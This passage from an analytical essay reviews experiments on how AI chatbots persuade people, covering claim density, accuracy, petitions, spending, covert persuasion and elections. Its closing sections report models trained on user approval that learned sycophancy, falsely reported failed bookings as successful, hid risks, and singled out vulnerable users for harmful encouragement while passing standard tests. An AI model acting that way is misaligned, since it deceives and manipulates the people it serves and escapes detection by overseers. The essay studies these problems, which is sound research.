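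The small effect of personalisation counts against the view that influence depends mainly on matching the message to the person. But any chatbot can learn about someone from their replies, so these experiments compared a conversation that already adapted to the participant with one where the chatbot also had more information about them at the start.

People may also differ in how far any argument moves them. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then randomly assigned them to talk with an AI that argued for or against it. The two conversations' effects differed by an estimated 17.5 points among the least movable quarter of participants and 39.1 points among the most movable quarter. The difference also varied by theory, from 18.3 points for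 a cover-up at Area 51 to 38.7 points for the idea that the 9/11 attacks were an inside job.

Some of these differences were predictable. People who trusted AI more moved further in either direction, while frequent users of AI moved less. Political identification, age, race and religiosity did not reliably predict how far people moved. These results support part of the dyadic view, because the same kind of conversation affected people very differently. They also suggest that researchers could add a few facts about the person to the list of features. However, trust in AI was not randomly assigned, so it may not be what causes the difference.

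### Why the number of claims may not be the cause

The *Levers* experiments randomised the prompt but not the number of claims, so the length, organisation or tone of the replies could have persuaded people, rather than the number of claims.

In the later experiments with debaters, when Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI's replies to human length and speed, its persuasive effect fell by 4.2 points. Participants' ratings of how strong its arguments were and how much they had learned each fell by about 11.8 points out of 100. Their ratings of how well it understood them and how much they enjoyed the conversation fell by only 6 or 7. If the limits had worked mainly by making the AI less pleasant to talk to, the second pair of ratings should have fallen more than the first.

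Length alone is also an unlikely explanation. When Hackenburg and colleagues put the number of claims and the number of words into the same statistical model, claims were more strongly related to persuasion. They then compared 13 groups of conversations, some with human persuaders and some with AI, on a scale that treats each doubling of claims as an equal step. The number of claims accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in persuasion between the groups. In a separate analysis of individual conversations that adjusted for the number of claims, they detected no remaining difference between AI and human persuaders.

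This is a close fit, but it rests on 13 averages, and the groups differed in more than their claims. Hackenburg and colleagues say their data cannot show why the number of claims predicts persuasion. Each claim might add a little, or a longer list might be more likely to include the one argument that a particular person finds convincing. People might also take a long list as a sign of a strong case without weighing the claims. In that case, trivial claims should work nearly as well as good ones, whereas they should do nothing if persuasion depends on finding the right argument. An experiment that varied the number and quality of claims while keeping the length fixed could separate these explanations.

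After coaching, the debaters made about 1.6 more claims per conversation, a rise of 54 per cent, but were not detectably more persuasive. This was a weak test of whether making more claims increases persuasion, because at 0.30 points per claim the expected gain was about half a point, which the experiment was too small to detect.

Election experiments also suggest that facts persuade. In *Persuading voters using human-artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned people to talk with an AI that supported one of the two leading candidates in the 2024 US presidential election or the 2025 national elections in Canada and Poland. The conversations changed candidate preferences by more than traditional video adverts usually do. The models persuaded with relevant facts and evidence, and made little use of sophisticated psychological techniques. According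 to Nature Asia (2025), evidence such as policy arguments also persuaded more than arguments about the candidates' personalities. Comparing the models' strategies leaves the same doubt about cause as counting claims does, because conversations about policy may differ from those about personality in other ways.

These results all concern opinions and voting preferences. Earlier work on petitions found that dense information was less effective at getting people to act.

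### Whether the facts have to be true

Most of the changes that made models more persuasive in the *Levers* experiments also made them less accurate. An AI with web search rated every claim from 0 to 100, and claims rated above 50 counted as accurate. Overall, 81 per cent of claims met that threshold. For the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, 62 per cent of claims were accurate with the information prompt, compared with 78 per cent with other prompts. In the 500 conversations that the program selected as most persuasive, 30 per cent of claims were inaccurate, compared with 16 per cent overall.

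This does not mean that false claims persuade better than true ones. One group of participants talked to a version of Llama 3.1 405B that was instructed to use fabricated information. It persuaded them 0.73 points less than the same model did with the ordinary information prompt, a difference that chance could explain. But the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points, so this was a weak test of what happens when a model makes many more false claims.

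Conditions with more inaccurate claims were not more persuasive once the researchers controlled for the total number of claims. Training open models to imitate successful conversations made their claims 4.9 percentage points more accurate without a detectable change in persuasion, so accuracy and persuasion don't have to move in opposite directions. *How do AI models persuade?*, an article by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), suggests that a model producing a great many facts eventually runs out of reliable ones, which would make inaccuracy a by-product of information density.

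Costello and colleagues varied accuracy much more. They ran three experiments with versions of GPT-4o, and in the third they told it to use only accurate and truthful arguments. The table shows how belief in the conspiracy theory changed on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Version of GPT-4o | Change when it argued for the theory | Change when it argued against | False claims when it argued for |
|---|---|---|---|
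| Safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% |
| Standard | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% |
| Standard, truthful arguments only | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% |

Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* reports that AIs are equally persuasive when telling the truth and when lying. The first two rows fit that description, but the third does not. The instruction to be truthful cut the model's ability to promote conspiracy theories by roughly two-thirds but had little effect on its ability to debunk them.

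Some of this fall came from the 15 per cent of conversations in which the model did not argue for the theory. In these, it often began with accurate facts and ended up arguing against the theory, and belief fell by 14.4 points. Costello and colleagues attribute the model's weaker performance largely to such cases, but judging by their figures, weaker arguments appear to have mattered at least as much. When the truthful model did argue for the theory, it raised belief by about 7.6 points, only 64 per cent of the standard model's 11.9. That drop is larger than the remaining drop from 7.6 to 4.6.

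The average number of checkable claims about the theory, across conversations in both directions, barely changed, from 12.6 to 12.0 per conversation, so information density alone would have predicted almost no change in persuasion. The instruction made the model slightly less persuasive when the evidence supported its position and much less persuasive when it did not. A researcher could describe this interaction by adding one feature, whether the position is true. The comparison is weaker because Costello and colleagues recruited the participants for each experiment separately.

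True claims can also mislead, for example when a model lists suspicious facts and leaves out the context that explains them. In the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims, arguing for the theory still raised belief by 11.5 points with the standard model and 5.1 with the truthful one. Participants also seem to have trouble noticing false claims. In the experiments with debaters, Hackenburg and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.05 between the share of false claims and participants' sense that their partner had lied or made things up.

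Lin and colleagues found that models supporting right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims in all three countries. In a commentary quoted in a Nature Asia press release, Vargiu and Nai warn that such uneven errors can spread even when models are explicitly told to be truthful.

Correcting false claims did work. After the model with its safeguards removed argued for a theory, a second conversation rebutted its false claims. Participants finished 5.8 points less convinced of the theory than they were at the start.

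### Two versions of GPT-4o

*Levers* compares the August 2024 and March 2025 versions of GPT-4o, which appeared to be the same size and to differ only in post-training that OpenAI did not disclose. Compared with the control group, the older version moved opinions by 8.62 points and the newer one by 11.76. A direct comparison put the gap at 3.50 points. Each tenfold increase in computation added 1.59 points, so a developer would need about 160 times as much computation to gain 3.50 points from size alone. The newer version also persuaded better than GPT-4.5 and Grok-3, which were probably much larger.

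This gap was emergent for people outside OpenAI in the sense that they didn't predict it. A forecast based only on a model's size, its prompt and its information about the user would have been the same for both versions. The gap doesn't show that the influence was unintended, because outsiders don't know what OpenAI was trying to achieve. It also isn't evidence that the effects of features aren't additive.

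The newer version's conversations contained signs of the change. The information prompt increased the number of claims more in the newer version than in the older one, and the share of the newer version's claims that were accurate was 12.5 percentage points lower. Counting and checking claims in test conversations before release would have given a warning, though not a reliable estimate of the gap. The result is therefore a serious problem for premise 1 if the features are design choices such as size and prompt, but a much smaller one if they are properties of the text the model writes.

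A fourth experiment by Costello and colleagues found an even larger difference between models. They told four newer models to argue for conspiracy theories and allowed them to invent evidence. Claude Opus 4.6 raised belief by 23.2 points, Grok 4 by 20.9 and Gemini 3 Pro by 16.1, but GPT-5.2 lowered it by 14.0. An observer could see why by reading GPT-5.2's replies, since it argued against the theory in 62.5 per cent of conversations and refused to take part in another 15.6 per cent. The share of false claims poorly predicted how persuasive the other three models were. Claude Opus 4.6 had the lowest share, at 41 per cent against more than 80 for the others, and the largest estimated effect.

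The newest models in the *Levers* experiments date from the first half of 2025, and developers have released several generations since. The number of claims still predicted persuasion when Hackenburg and colleagues tested later models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, but the size of the relationship may have changed. Their unrestricted AI made about 37 claims per conversation, far more than in even the most persuasive *Levers* conditions. Limits on length and speed cut that number by 25. At 0.30 points per claim, the cut should have reduced the AI's persuasive effect by 7.5 points, but the effect fell by 4.2. The two teams may have counted claims slightly differently, but the smaller drop suggests that each extra claim adds less as the total grows.

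## Whether the explanation holds for actions, other settings and everyday use

Premise 3 is that the same features matter outside the experiments that identified them. The clearest exception so far is political action. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, found that giving people a lot of information changed what they thought of a petition but was no better than other approaches at getting them to sign it.

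### Signing a petition

Their two experiments, in September 2025 and March 2026, collected 17,950 responses from 14,779 adults in the UK. Each participant rated their support for one of eight real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear war, child poverty and the treatment of pigs. Most then talked for about seven minutes with an AI instructed to persuade them to sign without revealing that aim. A control group talked with an AI about a neutral subject such as recycling. The researchers counted a signature only if the participant afterwards went to a separate web page, entered their name and email address, and agreed to receive emails from the organisation behind the petition.

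The conversations raised the share of people who signed a petition by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. In the first experiment, participants also gave the organisation 8 pence more of their bonus, and they were 11.3 percentage points more likely to keep supporting it when they could move their donation to another charity. They made 2.3 more clicks in a dull task that earned the organisation money, but this effect was no longer distinguishable from chance when the researchers left out the petition on child poverty.

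The first experiment combined five models with three kinds of prompt, which made 15 persuasive conditions. One kind of prompt asked for facts about the petition's subject, another asked for facts about the organisation, and the third was drawn at random from a pool of 200. The second experiment compared eight strategies. If people signed because the AI had changed their minds, the conditions that most increased support for the petition should also have produced the most signatures.

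| Result | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between effects on support and on signing | 0.05 (−0.47 to 0.55) | 0.18 (−0.60 to 0.79) |
| Correlation between reported learning and effect on support | 0.87 (0.65 to 0.96) | 0.85 (0.36 to 0.97) |
| Correlation between reported learning and effect on signing | −0.15 (−0.62 to 0.39) | −0.16 (−0.78 to 0.61) |
| Rise in signing with facts about the issue | 12 points | 16 points |
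| Rise in signing with other prompts | 13 points | 20 points |

Reported learning is how much new information participants felt they had gained. The 95 per cent intervals in brackets come from a standard formula that uses each correlation and the number of conditions.

### How much the missing correlation shows

The intervals in the top row are wide enough to include a true correlation of 0.5 in the first experiment and 0.7 in the second, so changes in support and signing could still be fairly closely related. Random error also makes correlations look weaker than they are. Each condition in the first experiment had about 430 people, so chance could move its signing rate by up to 4.7 points in either direction. If the conditions really differed by only a few points, that much noise would hide most of the pattern.

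Noise was less of a problem in the second experiment, which had about 1,000 people for each strategy. The strategies' effects on signing differed by more than chance would usually produce. About 69 per cent of the variation between them was real, according to the *I*² calculation used in meta-analysis. But a correlation across eight strategies can change a lot if one of them is an outlier.

The evidence about information is stronger. In the first experiment, the interval for the relationship between learning and support lies entirely above the one for learning and signing. That analysis was unplanned, but the researchers registered it in advance for the second experiment and found the same pattern. The comparison between prompts also uses thousands of people's answers rather than eight or 15 averages. In the second experiment, the signing rate was about 4 points lower with facts about the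 issue than with the other strategies, and chance would rarely produce a gap that large. We can be fairly confident that information isn't why some conversations win more signatures than others, but much less confident that opinions and signatures are unrelated.

### Why facts might change minds without producing signatures

One explanation is that opinions and actions change through different mechanisms. Political scientists distinguish between persuading people who disagree and mobilising people who already agree. Hackenburg and colleagues found that the AI affected support mainly among people who did not already support the petition, and affected signing mainly among those who did. A separate check suggested that the smaller effect on supporters' opinions was not due to their already being near the top of the seven-point scale, with little room to move.

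For example, one of the petitions opposed facial recognition. Someone who already worries about the technology may know the main arguments but never have got round to signing anything, and a good reminder would get their signature. Someone who has no objection to it may learn facts from the AI that make them less comfortable with it, but still not want to sign. The AI's effects on opinions and on signing could therefore both be regular and predictable without being correlated.

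The ranking of the strategies partly fits this explanation. Planning when and where to act raised signing by 21.2 points, and leading people through a series of growing commitments raised it by 20.6. A prompt that let the model combine all the strategies did best, at 23.7 points, and facts about the issue did worst, at 16.2. But with 1,000 people per strategy, differences of up to about 4 points could easily be due to chance, so we can't tell whether the combined prompt worked better than the planning strategy.

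Another explanation is that action has no stable mechanism, or at least none that these strategies reach. After the conversation, participants rated how strongly they had experienced the feelings or thoughts that each strategy aimed to produce. The strategies mostly worked as designed. For example, people who got the emotional appeal reported emotion. Yet the effects on signing differed little between strategies, all falling within 7.5 points of each other. The effects on support varied far more, from 0.02 to 0.25 standard deviations.

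A simpler possibility is that most of the effect comes from something all eight strategies share. Even the weakest strategy raised signing by 16.2 points. All the persuasive conversations were about the petition and sought a signature, whereas the control conversations were about something else. Many sympathetic people might sign just because they spent seven minutes on a cause, or because a polite conversation partner asked them to help. In the earlier equation, the baseline would then be large and the feature effects small. Researchers could test this with a control in which the AI neutrally describes the petition and asks once whether the person would like to sign.

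If that turned out to be right, influence on signing would be structured, but the list of features would be nearly useless for comparing persuasive systems, because almost any system that asked people to sign would do about as well as any other. A developer who had a model make fewer claims so that it would be less persuasive would have little effect on how many signatures it collected.

### Choices about money

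AI can also change people's financial decisions. In Greubel, Guhling and Herweg's *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (2026), participants chose between two virtual index funds, one strictly better than the other. The share choosing the better fund rose by more than 20 percentage points when a chatbot promoted it and fell by almost 30 points when a chatbot promoted the worse one. Human advisers with a financial incentive also steered people, but less effectively.

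An accurate comparison of the two funds could only favour the better one, so sound evidence can't explain why people chose the other. The chatbot may have used false claims, irrelevant ones or no facts at all, so this result neither confirms nor rules out an effect of the number of claims. It does show that a chatbot can strongly influence a choice even when the facts favour the other option. By contrast, the truthful version of GPT-4o that Costello and colleagues tested lost most of its ability to promote conspiracy theories.

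Advice can also change what people do with a belief they already hold. In *What Would Jeeves Do?*, Gorodnichenko and Heil (2026) surveyed about 4,000 Americans in July 2026 and randomly divided them into four groups. One group learned the actual past rate of inflation, another talked with an AI for up to five minutes about inflation and their own finances, a third did both, and the last did neither. This design lets the researchers test whether talking to the AI changes how people adjust their spending when their expectations change.

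Participants mostly asked about their household budgets, and the AI generally recommended cutting back. The conversation changed how expected inflation affected both planned and actual spending, but it left people's uncertainty about inflation, their explanations for it and their understanding of economics largely unchanged. Gorodnichenko and Heil suggest that people may know what is going to happen without knowing what to do about it.

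This supports the idea that opinions and actions have separate mechanisms. Measuring only economic beliefs would have missed the change in spending and made the AI's influence look small. The finding also suggests measuring whether the AI recommends a specific action, which counts of factual claims leave out.

### What research on human messages adds

Researchers had trouble finding general rules for persuasion long before chatbots. *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness* (O'Keefe and Hoeken, 2021) reviewed 1,149 studies of 30 writing choices, such as whether to tell a story or mention opposing arguments. On average, these choices made little difference. Their effects also varied so much between studies that a choice that helped one message could easily harm the next. This was true even when researchers tried to specify when a choice should help.

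Political campaigns have had similar results. Hewitt, who also co-led the petition experiments, and his colleagues analysed 146 experiments that American campaigns ran on their own adverts in 2018 and 2020, with more than 500,000 respondents in total. *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* (2024) reports that some adverts worked better than others, but common theories about what makes an advert persuasive had limited power to predict which ones, and how well the theories predicted this depended on the context. A campaign could identify its best advert by testing it on voters, but could not reliably pick it in advance from its features. This is close to the view that influence is emergent in the sense of unpredicted.

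AI conversations might be more regular. Studies of human messages usually compare a few texts, and two texts that differ in their use of stories, for instance, will also differ in wording, quality and examples. Some of the inconsistency that O'Keefe and Hoeken found may come from these accidental differences. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) point out in *Testing Theories of Political Persuasion Using AI* that a language model can produce many versions of an argument in real time while keeping the tone, style and format consistent. They compare the model to a very well-trained actor in a laboratory experiment.

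An AI can also vary a feature much more than a human writer would. A 30-second advert has no room for the 15 or more extra claims that one prompt produced in the *Levers* experiments. And because a chatbot can answer objections, its facts are more likely to be relevant to the reader.

These advantages help with accidental differences between messages, but they don't remove differences between audiences, elections and outcomes, which is where the campaigns' rules failed. The *Levers* experiments covered many topics, but only with paid British participants who rated their agreement. When Hackenburg and colleagues changed the outcome to signing, the choice of strategy mattered much less and their ranking changed. This looks much like what O'Keefe and Hoeken found for human messages. The strong effect of information on opinions is the unusual result that needs explaining, and assuming that it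 extends to other outcomes without testing them would be risky.

Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier research, including a study by O'Keefe and work on vaccination and other subjects, in which effects on attitudes did not always match effects on behaviour.

### Other countries, topics and people

Voting preferences are an easier test for the explanation than petitions, because they are closer to opinions. In the election experiments by Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, AI conversations moved Trump supporters almost 4 points towards Kamala Harris on a 100-point scale, and moved opposition supporters in Canada and Poland by up to 10 points. *AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025), an AFP report in Vanguard, quotes David Rand, a senior researcher on the project, as saying that about one in 25 US participants changed how they said they would vote, as did roughly one in ten in Canada and Poland.

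The report also says that chatbots instructed not to use facts were far less persuasive. This is better evidence than a comparison of strategies the models chose, because the researchers set the instruction. The ban may have changed other things about the replies, but the result suggests that the link between facts and opinions holds for candidates as well as policies.

However, how much a conversation changes people's minds clearly depends on the setting. Scientific American reports that the largest shift in the same research came from a separate experiment with 500 people on a proposal to legalise psychedelics in Massachusetts. It also reports that people who knew less about politics were easier to persuade. Both findings make sense if people change their minds more when they have heard less about a subject. Almost every American voter had heard a lot about Trump by the autumn of 2024,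 but few had thought much about psychedelics policy. Differences between countries might have a similar explanation, though Canada and Poland also differ from the United States in their parties, media and voting systems. Google DeepMind's researchers also found that effects differed by country and subject area.

Differences of this kind don't refute premise 3 if familiarity with a subject reliably reduces the effect. But this explanation was proposed after the results were known, and it will be more convincing once someone uses it to predict the effect in a new country or on a new topic. *Just the Facts* (2026), a study of conversations about conspiracy theories, measured two possible features of this kind before the AI said anything: how many counterarguments people had already encountered, and whether their friends and family shared the belief.

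Intending to vote for someone is also different from voting, as Rand notes. Facts may well affect which candidate people choose, because choosing resembles forming an opinion. But going to the polling station is an action, and the petition experiments suggest that facts might do little to increase turnout. If so, a campaign whose supporters often don't vote would need a different kind of chatbot from a campaign with few supporters, and a safety test designed for one kind of chatbot could miss the other.

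### Eight weeks with an ordinary chatbot

In all the experiments so far, researchers chose the subject of the conversation, which users normally choose themselves. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Kalla, 2026) tested whether a chatbot could persuade people while they used it normally.

Kalla randomly divided 3,160 participants into three groups. The first used a custom-built chatbot instructed to argue secretly against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. The second used the same kind of chatbot without that instruction. The third did the same as the second, then had one openly persuasive conversation. After eight weeks, the secret persuasion had shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation shifted them by 0.36. On a question with two possible answers, the effects were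 1 and 21 percentage points.

If the groups were equal in size, the 95 per cent interval for a simple comparison between two of them would extend about 0.085 standard deviations either side of the estimate. The effect of secret persuasion could therefore be zero, and is unlikely to be much more than 0.12 standard deviations, which is a third of the effect of the open conversation.

The third group is what makes this result informative. Without it, a small effect might mean that people had fixed views on this particular policy. Since one direct conversation moved similar people a long way, the policy and the participants can't be the reason. Three other explanations remain:

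- People rarely raised the policy, so the chatbot had few chances to argue.
- They raised it but controlled the conversation, for example by asking for a short summary and then moving on.
- The chatbot argued at length, but arguments slipped into ordinary help are less convincing.

Low exposure could account for the whole result. Since 0.034 is about 9 per cent of 0.36, the average would match what Kalla found if only about 9 per cent of participants ever had a conversation about the policy that worked as well as the open one, and the rest were unaffected. If instead everyone discussed the policy at length, the same average would mean that secret persuasion was only about a tenth as effective as open persuasion. These two possibilities have very different implications for a subject that people ask about every day.

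Researchers could use the chat logs to separate them. The secret instruction can't affect a conversation until the user first mentions the policy, so the people who mention it should be similar in the secret and ordinary groups. Comparing only those people would show how well the hidden arguments worked on users who encountered them. The number and length of the policy discussions would show how much users limited those discussions.

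Secrecy probably doesn't explain the small effect. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) tested disclosure on 60 British policy issues by showing some participants a notice that the chatbot intended to persuade them, along with its exact instructions. Persuasion fell by an estimated 2 points or more on every issue. The statistical method pulls the estimates for individual issues towards the overall average, so the agreement across all 60 is weaker evidence than it seems, but the direction is clear. If openness weakens persuasion, hiding the aim should have made Kalla's chatbot more persuasive.

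Disclosure doesn't always have this effect. When Greubel and colleagues presented their chatbot as coming from a bank and disclosed the bank's interest, the chatbot steered people's choice of fund just as strongly. The bank's disclosure may have been weaker than a full copy of the instructions, or people may treat investment advice differently from political arguments. Either way, a warning that reduces influence in one setting might fail in another, and premise 3 rules out that kind of instability.

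Timing may also have exaggerated the gap. The third group had its persuasive conversation at the end, whereas some of the hidden arguments came weeks earlier, so their effects had time to fade. In earlier experiments, well over half of an AI's effect on opinion usually disappeared within about a month. Fading could explain part of the tenfold difference, but probably not most of it.

Kalla concludes that survey experiments likely overstate the danger that AI persuasion poses to democracies. This is convincing for political subjects that people seldom discuss with a chatbot, but less so for money, health or relationships, because users bring those subjects up themselves. Most of Gorodnichenko and Heil's participants, for example, asked about their budgets. Kalla's experiment also doesn't show whether the number of claims matters in everyday use, because it compared kinds of conversation without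 varying how much information they contained.

### Getting people into the conversation

Kalla's result suggests splitting influence on a population into two parts. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose to Democratic Societies*, similarly distinguish between whether people receive a message and whether they accept it. In its simplest form:

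average effect = share of people who have the conversation × average effect on those people

Laboratory experiments measure how far a conversation moves people's opinions, and they pay participants so that nearly all of them have the conversation. Outside the laboratory, the share of people who have one can be tiny. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* describes American campaigns that used chatbots to text voters before the November 2026 elections. One firm, Vector Political, said it had sent more than 3 million messages, which led to more than 35,000 conversations, or about 12 for every 1,000 messages. If each conversation moved a person's opinion by 10 points, the average effect would be 0.12 points per message. The campaigns were not always trying to change minds, as some of the chatbots also collected information about what voters cared about.

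A laboratory study can therefore describe the mechanism correctly and still predict the total effect poorly. If a model changes beliefs twice as much per conversation as another model, but half as many people are willing to talk to it, it will have no more influence on the public. The features that make people start and continue a conversation may also differ from those that persuade them. For example, dense factual replies might persuade paid participants but bore ordinary users, and then the most persuasive model in an experiment would not be the most influential one in everyday use.

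An AI can hold a conversation for almost nothing, but campaigns still have to pay to reach people. Simon reports that Chen and colleagues estimate the cost of AI persuasion at $48 to $75 per persuaded voter once these expenses are included, compared with $100 for traditional methods. That saving is useful, but much smaller than the difference between the cost of running a chatbot and a canvasser's wages.

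The estimate accompanies an experiment on immigration policy with 5,198 people. Chatbots and human persuaders both changed attitudes and still had an effect five weeks later, and Chen and colleagues could not distinguish the chatbots' effect from the humans'. The experiments with debaters showed that more recent models are more persuasive than people, but a more persuasive model doesn't make anyone more likely to answer a campaign's text.

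*Can AI Change Your View?* (2025) describes a field experiment on Reddit in which researchers posted AI-written replies without telling users. They used a forum where members post their opinions to hear counterarguments. This was closer to real life than a paid survey, but like a survey, it avoided the problem of getting people's attention, since these users had asked others to try to change their minds.

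### The 2026 midterm elections

The American midterm elections on 3 November 2026 were the first in which campaigns used AI-generated material on a large scale. CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway the US midterm elections* reports that spending on AI-generated adverts rose from about $50,000 in 2024 to more than $187 million. NHPR's *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (2026) reports that more than 90 per cent of this money supported Republicans. Many of those candidates lost, and the Democrats won by a landslide, as many polls had predicted.

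In Michigan, for example, the Republican Mike Rogers released an AI-generated video of his opponent, Abdul El-Sayed, hiding inside a Trojan horse with other left-wing politicians. El-Sayed won. Strategists told NHPR that such videos are often too absurd to work and that voters respond better to true stories told by real people.

Foreign campaigns seem to have had little success either. The analysis firm Graphika found that three China-linked groups of accounts on X drew most of their attention from within their own circles. Saifuddin Ahmed, a communication researcher quoted by CNA, expects most small operations to fail at the first hurdle, which is reaching an audience. Evidence from India is consistent with this. In *The hype versus the reality of generative AI in elections*, Chauchard and Garimella (2026) examined WhatsApp images that people in Uttar Pradesh donated for research after the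 2024 election. At least 1.1 per cent were AI-generated, and most of those were harmless greetings, religious pictures or patriotic art.

In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) draws the strong conclusion from this kind of evidence that success in studies has not translated into persuasion in the real world. He argues that if every campaign and intelligence agency has access to superhuman persuasion, we should be able to see it working, and we don't.

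The adverts are poor evidence for this because a short video, unlike a chatbot, can't answer an objection or produce 37 factual claims. There is also no control group. Rogers might have lost by more without the video, and candidates who are already behind may be more willing to try something new. The accuracy of the polls doesn't rule out persuasion either, because people AI had already persuaded would have told pollsters their new opinions.

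Conversations are more relevant, but there were too few of them to have a detectable effect on election results. If Vector Political's 35,000 conversations had changed votes at the rate found among Americans in the election experiments, one in 25, they would have changed 1,400 votes, spread over many contests. Ordinary polling errors are much larger than that. The effects could also cancel out if both parties used chatbots equally well.

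The election showed no visible effect of AI conversations, but this is only weak evidence that the conversations have small effects on the people who take part. Suppose someone starts out thinking that large and small effects are equally likely. The election would be certain to show no sign of small effects, and would have a 90 per cent chance of showing no sign of large ones, because so few voters took part in the conversations. Seeing no effect therefore lowers the probability of large effects only from 50 to 47 per cent.

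The election is better evidence against a different claim, that AI had already changed the views of a large part of the electorate. If there were only a 30 per cent chance of missing a change that big, the same calculation would lower the claim's probability from 50 to 23 per cent. These figures are illustrative. Some influence would be hard to see however large it was, because researchers depend on social media companies for data, private messages are difficult to study, and covert operations sometimes come to light long after an election. Saifuddin also warns that AI-generated fakes may gradually reduce trust in institutions, which an election result would not measure.

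## Influence that developers did not intend

Premise 4 is that unintended influence also works through a few features, and that developers can foresee it. This influence is a side effect of other tasks the chatbot performs, such as giving advice or improving a draft of a post.

Showing that a feature caused an effect takes different evidence from showing that someone could have foreseen it. The cause can be traced afterwards, for example by removing one instruction and seeing the effect disappear. Foresight requires predicting the effect from what is known beforehand. Crash investigators often find the part that failed, but this doesn't mean that the engineers could have predicted the crash. A forecast can also get the direction of a change right but its form or size wrong.

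### How approval becomes a reward

In post-training, developers often use a reward model that predicts how highly people will rate a reply. This procedure does not distinguish replies that people rate highly for being helpful from those they rate highly for being flattering.

In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) work out when reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) makes a model agree more often with users who are wrong. In an idealised version of the training, each reply's new probability is its old probability multiplied by e^(βr), rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. Here *r* is the reply's reward and β measures how hard the training pushes towards high rewards.

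Suppose a model agrees with a false statement 40 per cent of the time and corrects it 60 per cent of the time, and agreeing gets a reward of 1 while correcting gets 0. With β = 1, agreement has a weight of 0.4 × 2.72 = 1.09 against 0.6 for correction, so the model agrees 64 per cent of the time. With β = 2, it agrees 83 per cent of the time. A model that originally agreed only 1 per cent of the time would agree 2.7 per cent of the time with β = 1, so the drift is largest where the model was initially unsure.

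Weak optimization for reward makes a model agree with users more often if agreeing replies earn a higher average reward than corrections. Under stronger optimization, a few agreeing replies with very high rewards can increase agreement even if corrections earn more on average.

A developer can check this before training by having the original model write many replies, sorting them into agreement and correction, and comparing their rewards. In experiments by Shapira and colleagues, the gap in rewards predicted which way the model would drift. This is the best evidence that developers can foresee unintended influence. But they have to know what to sort by, since comparing agreement with correction would not reveal that the reward model also gives higher rewards to guilt trips. The gap also predicts only what the model will write, not how far readers' beliefs will move.

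### Learning to manipulate simulated users

An earlier experiment showed how extreme the results of training on approval could be. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, took a small model that already had safety training, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and repeatedly retrained it on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Other language models played the users. The model learned different behaviour in each of four settings:

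- **Therapy:** users wanted to do something harmful, such as taking drugs, and rewarded support. The model learned to encourage them.
- **Booking:** the booking tool failed, and users disliked hearing about it. The model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded.
- **Advice:** users were unsure whether to try something risky, such as smoking, and gave higher ratings later if they had tried it and enjoyed it. The model learned to leave out the risks.
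- **Politics:** users' questions revealed their opinions. The model learned to agree strongly, however extreme the opinion.

In a further test of the therapy setting, only 2 per cent of users rewarded harmful encouragement. Their background descriptions suggested that they were gullible or depended on the chatbot. The model learned to give these users harmful encouragement while behaving well with almost everyone else. It still did so when the descriptions didn't mention gullibility.

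This influence clearly depends on the combination of person and system, as the dyadic view holds. It is also easy to describe, because one feature of the user determines how the model behaves. But a developer could easily miss it. A random sample of 100 conversations would have a 13 per cent chance of including no vulnerable users, and a test without the cues that identify them would never trigger the behaviour. On standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity, the model scored the same as it had before the training.

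Attempts to fix the problem had mixed results. Adding ordinary safety examples, even as three-quarters of the training data, did little to reduce the harmful behaviour. Removing conversations that another model judged harmful often helped, but in the booking setting the model switched from lying about bookings to another form of manipulation, talking users out of travelling. For instance, it asked whether they really wanted to visit New York in such bad weather.

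Williams and colleagues expected influence of this kind, because earlier theoretical work had argued that a system trained to win approval has an incentive to influence whoever gives it. They designed the four settings to test that idea. They did not expect the filters to work so poorly, or the switch from lying to discouragement. The users were simulated, so no real person's beliefs could be affected, and because Williams and colleagues chose how those users gave ratings, the experiment can't show how common such manipulation would be among real users.

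### Training on real users' reactions

Meta has since trained models on the reactions of real people. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) used the heart emoji that users of the company's chatbot can attach to a reply. They trained a reward model on a million examples to predict which replies would get a heart, then used it to score ten versions of the chatbot that they had not trained to attract hearts. The scores correlated at 0.95 with the change in hearts when real users tried each version. With only ten versions, the 95 per cent interval runs from about 0.80 to 0.99, but even a correlation of 0.80 would make the scores a good predictor.

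They then trained new versions to earn hearts as well as to be helpful and safe. In a live test, the version that gave hearts the most weight received 28 per cent more of them than the ordinary version. Its tone was noticeably bubblier, and its scores for helpfulness and safety fell.

With further optimization for user approval, the model began to end its replies with lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!", which nobody had planned. Users often give a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, so a warm farewell attracts one. Han and colleagues had noticed this habit in their data, and someone might have guessed what it would lead to. They could not have detected the problem from the reward model's average score, because it rises whether users are grateful for good advice or responding to an affectionate goodbye. It is easier to predict how much users will approve of a model than what the model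 will do to get that approval.

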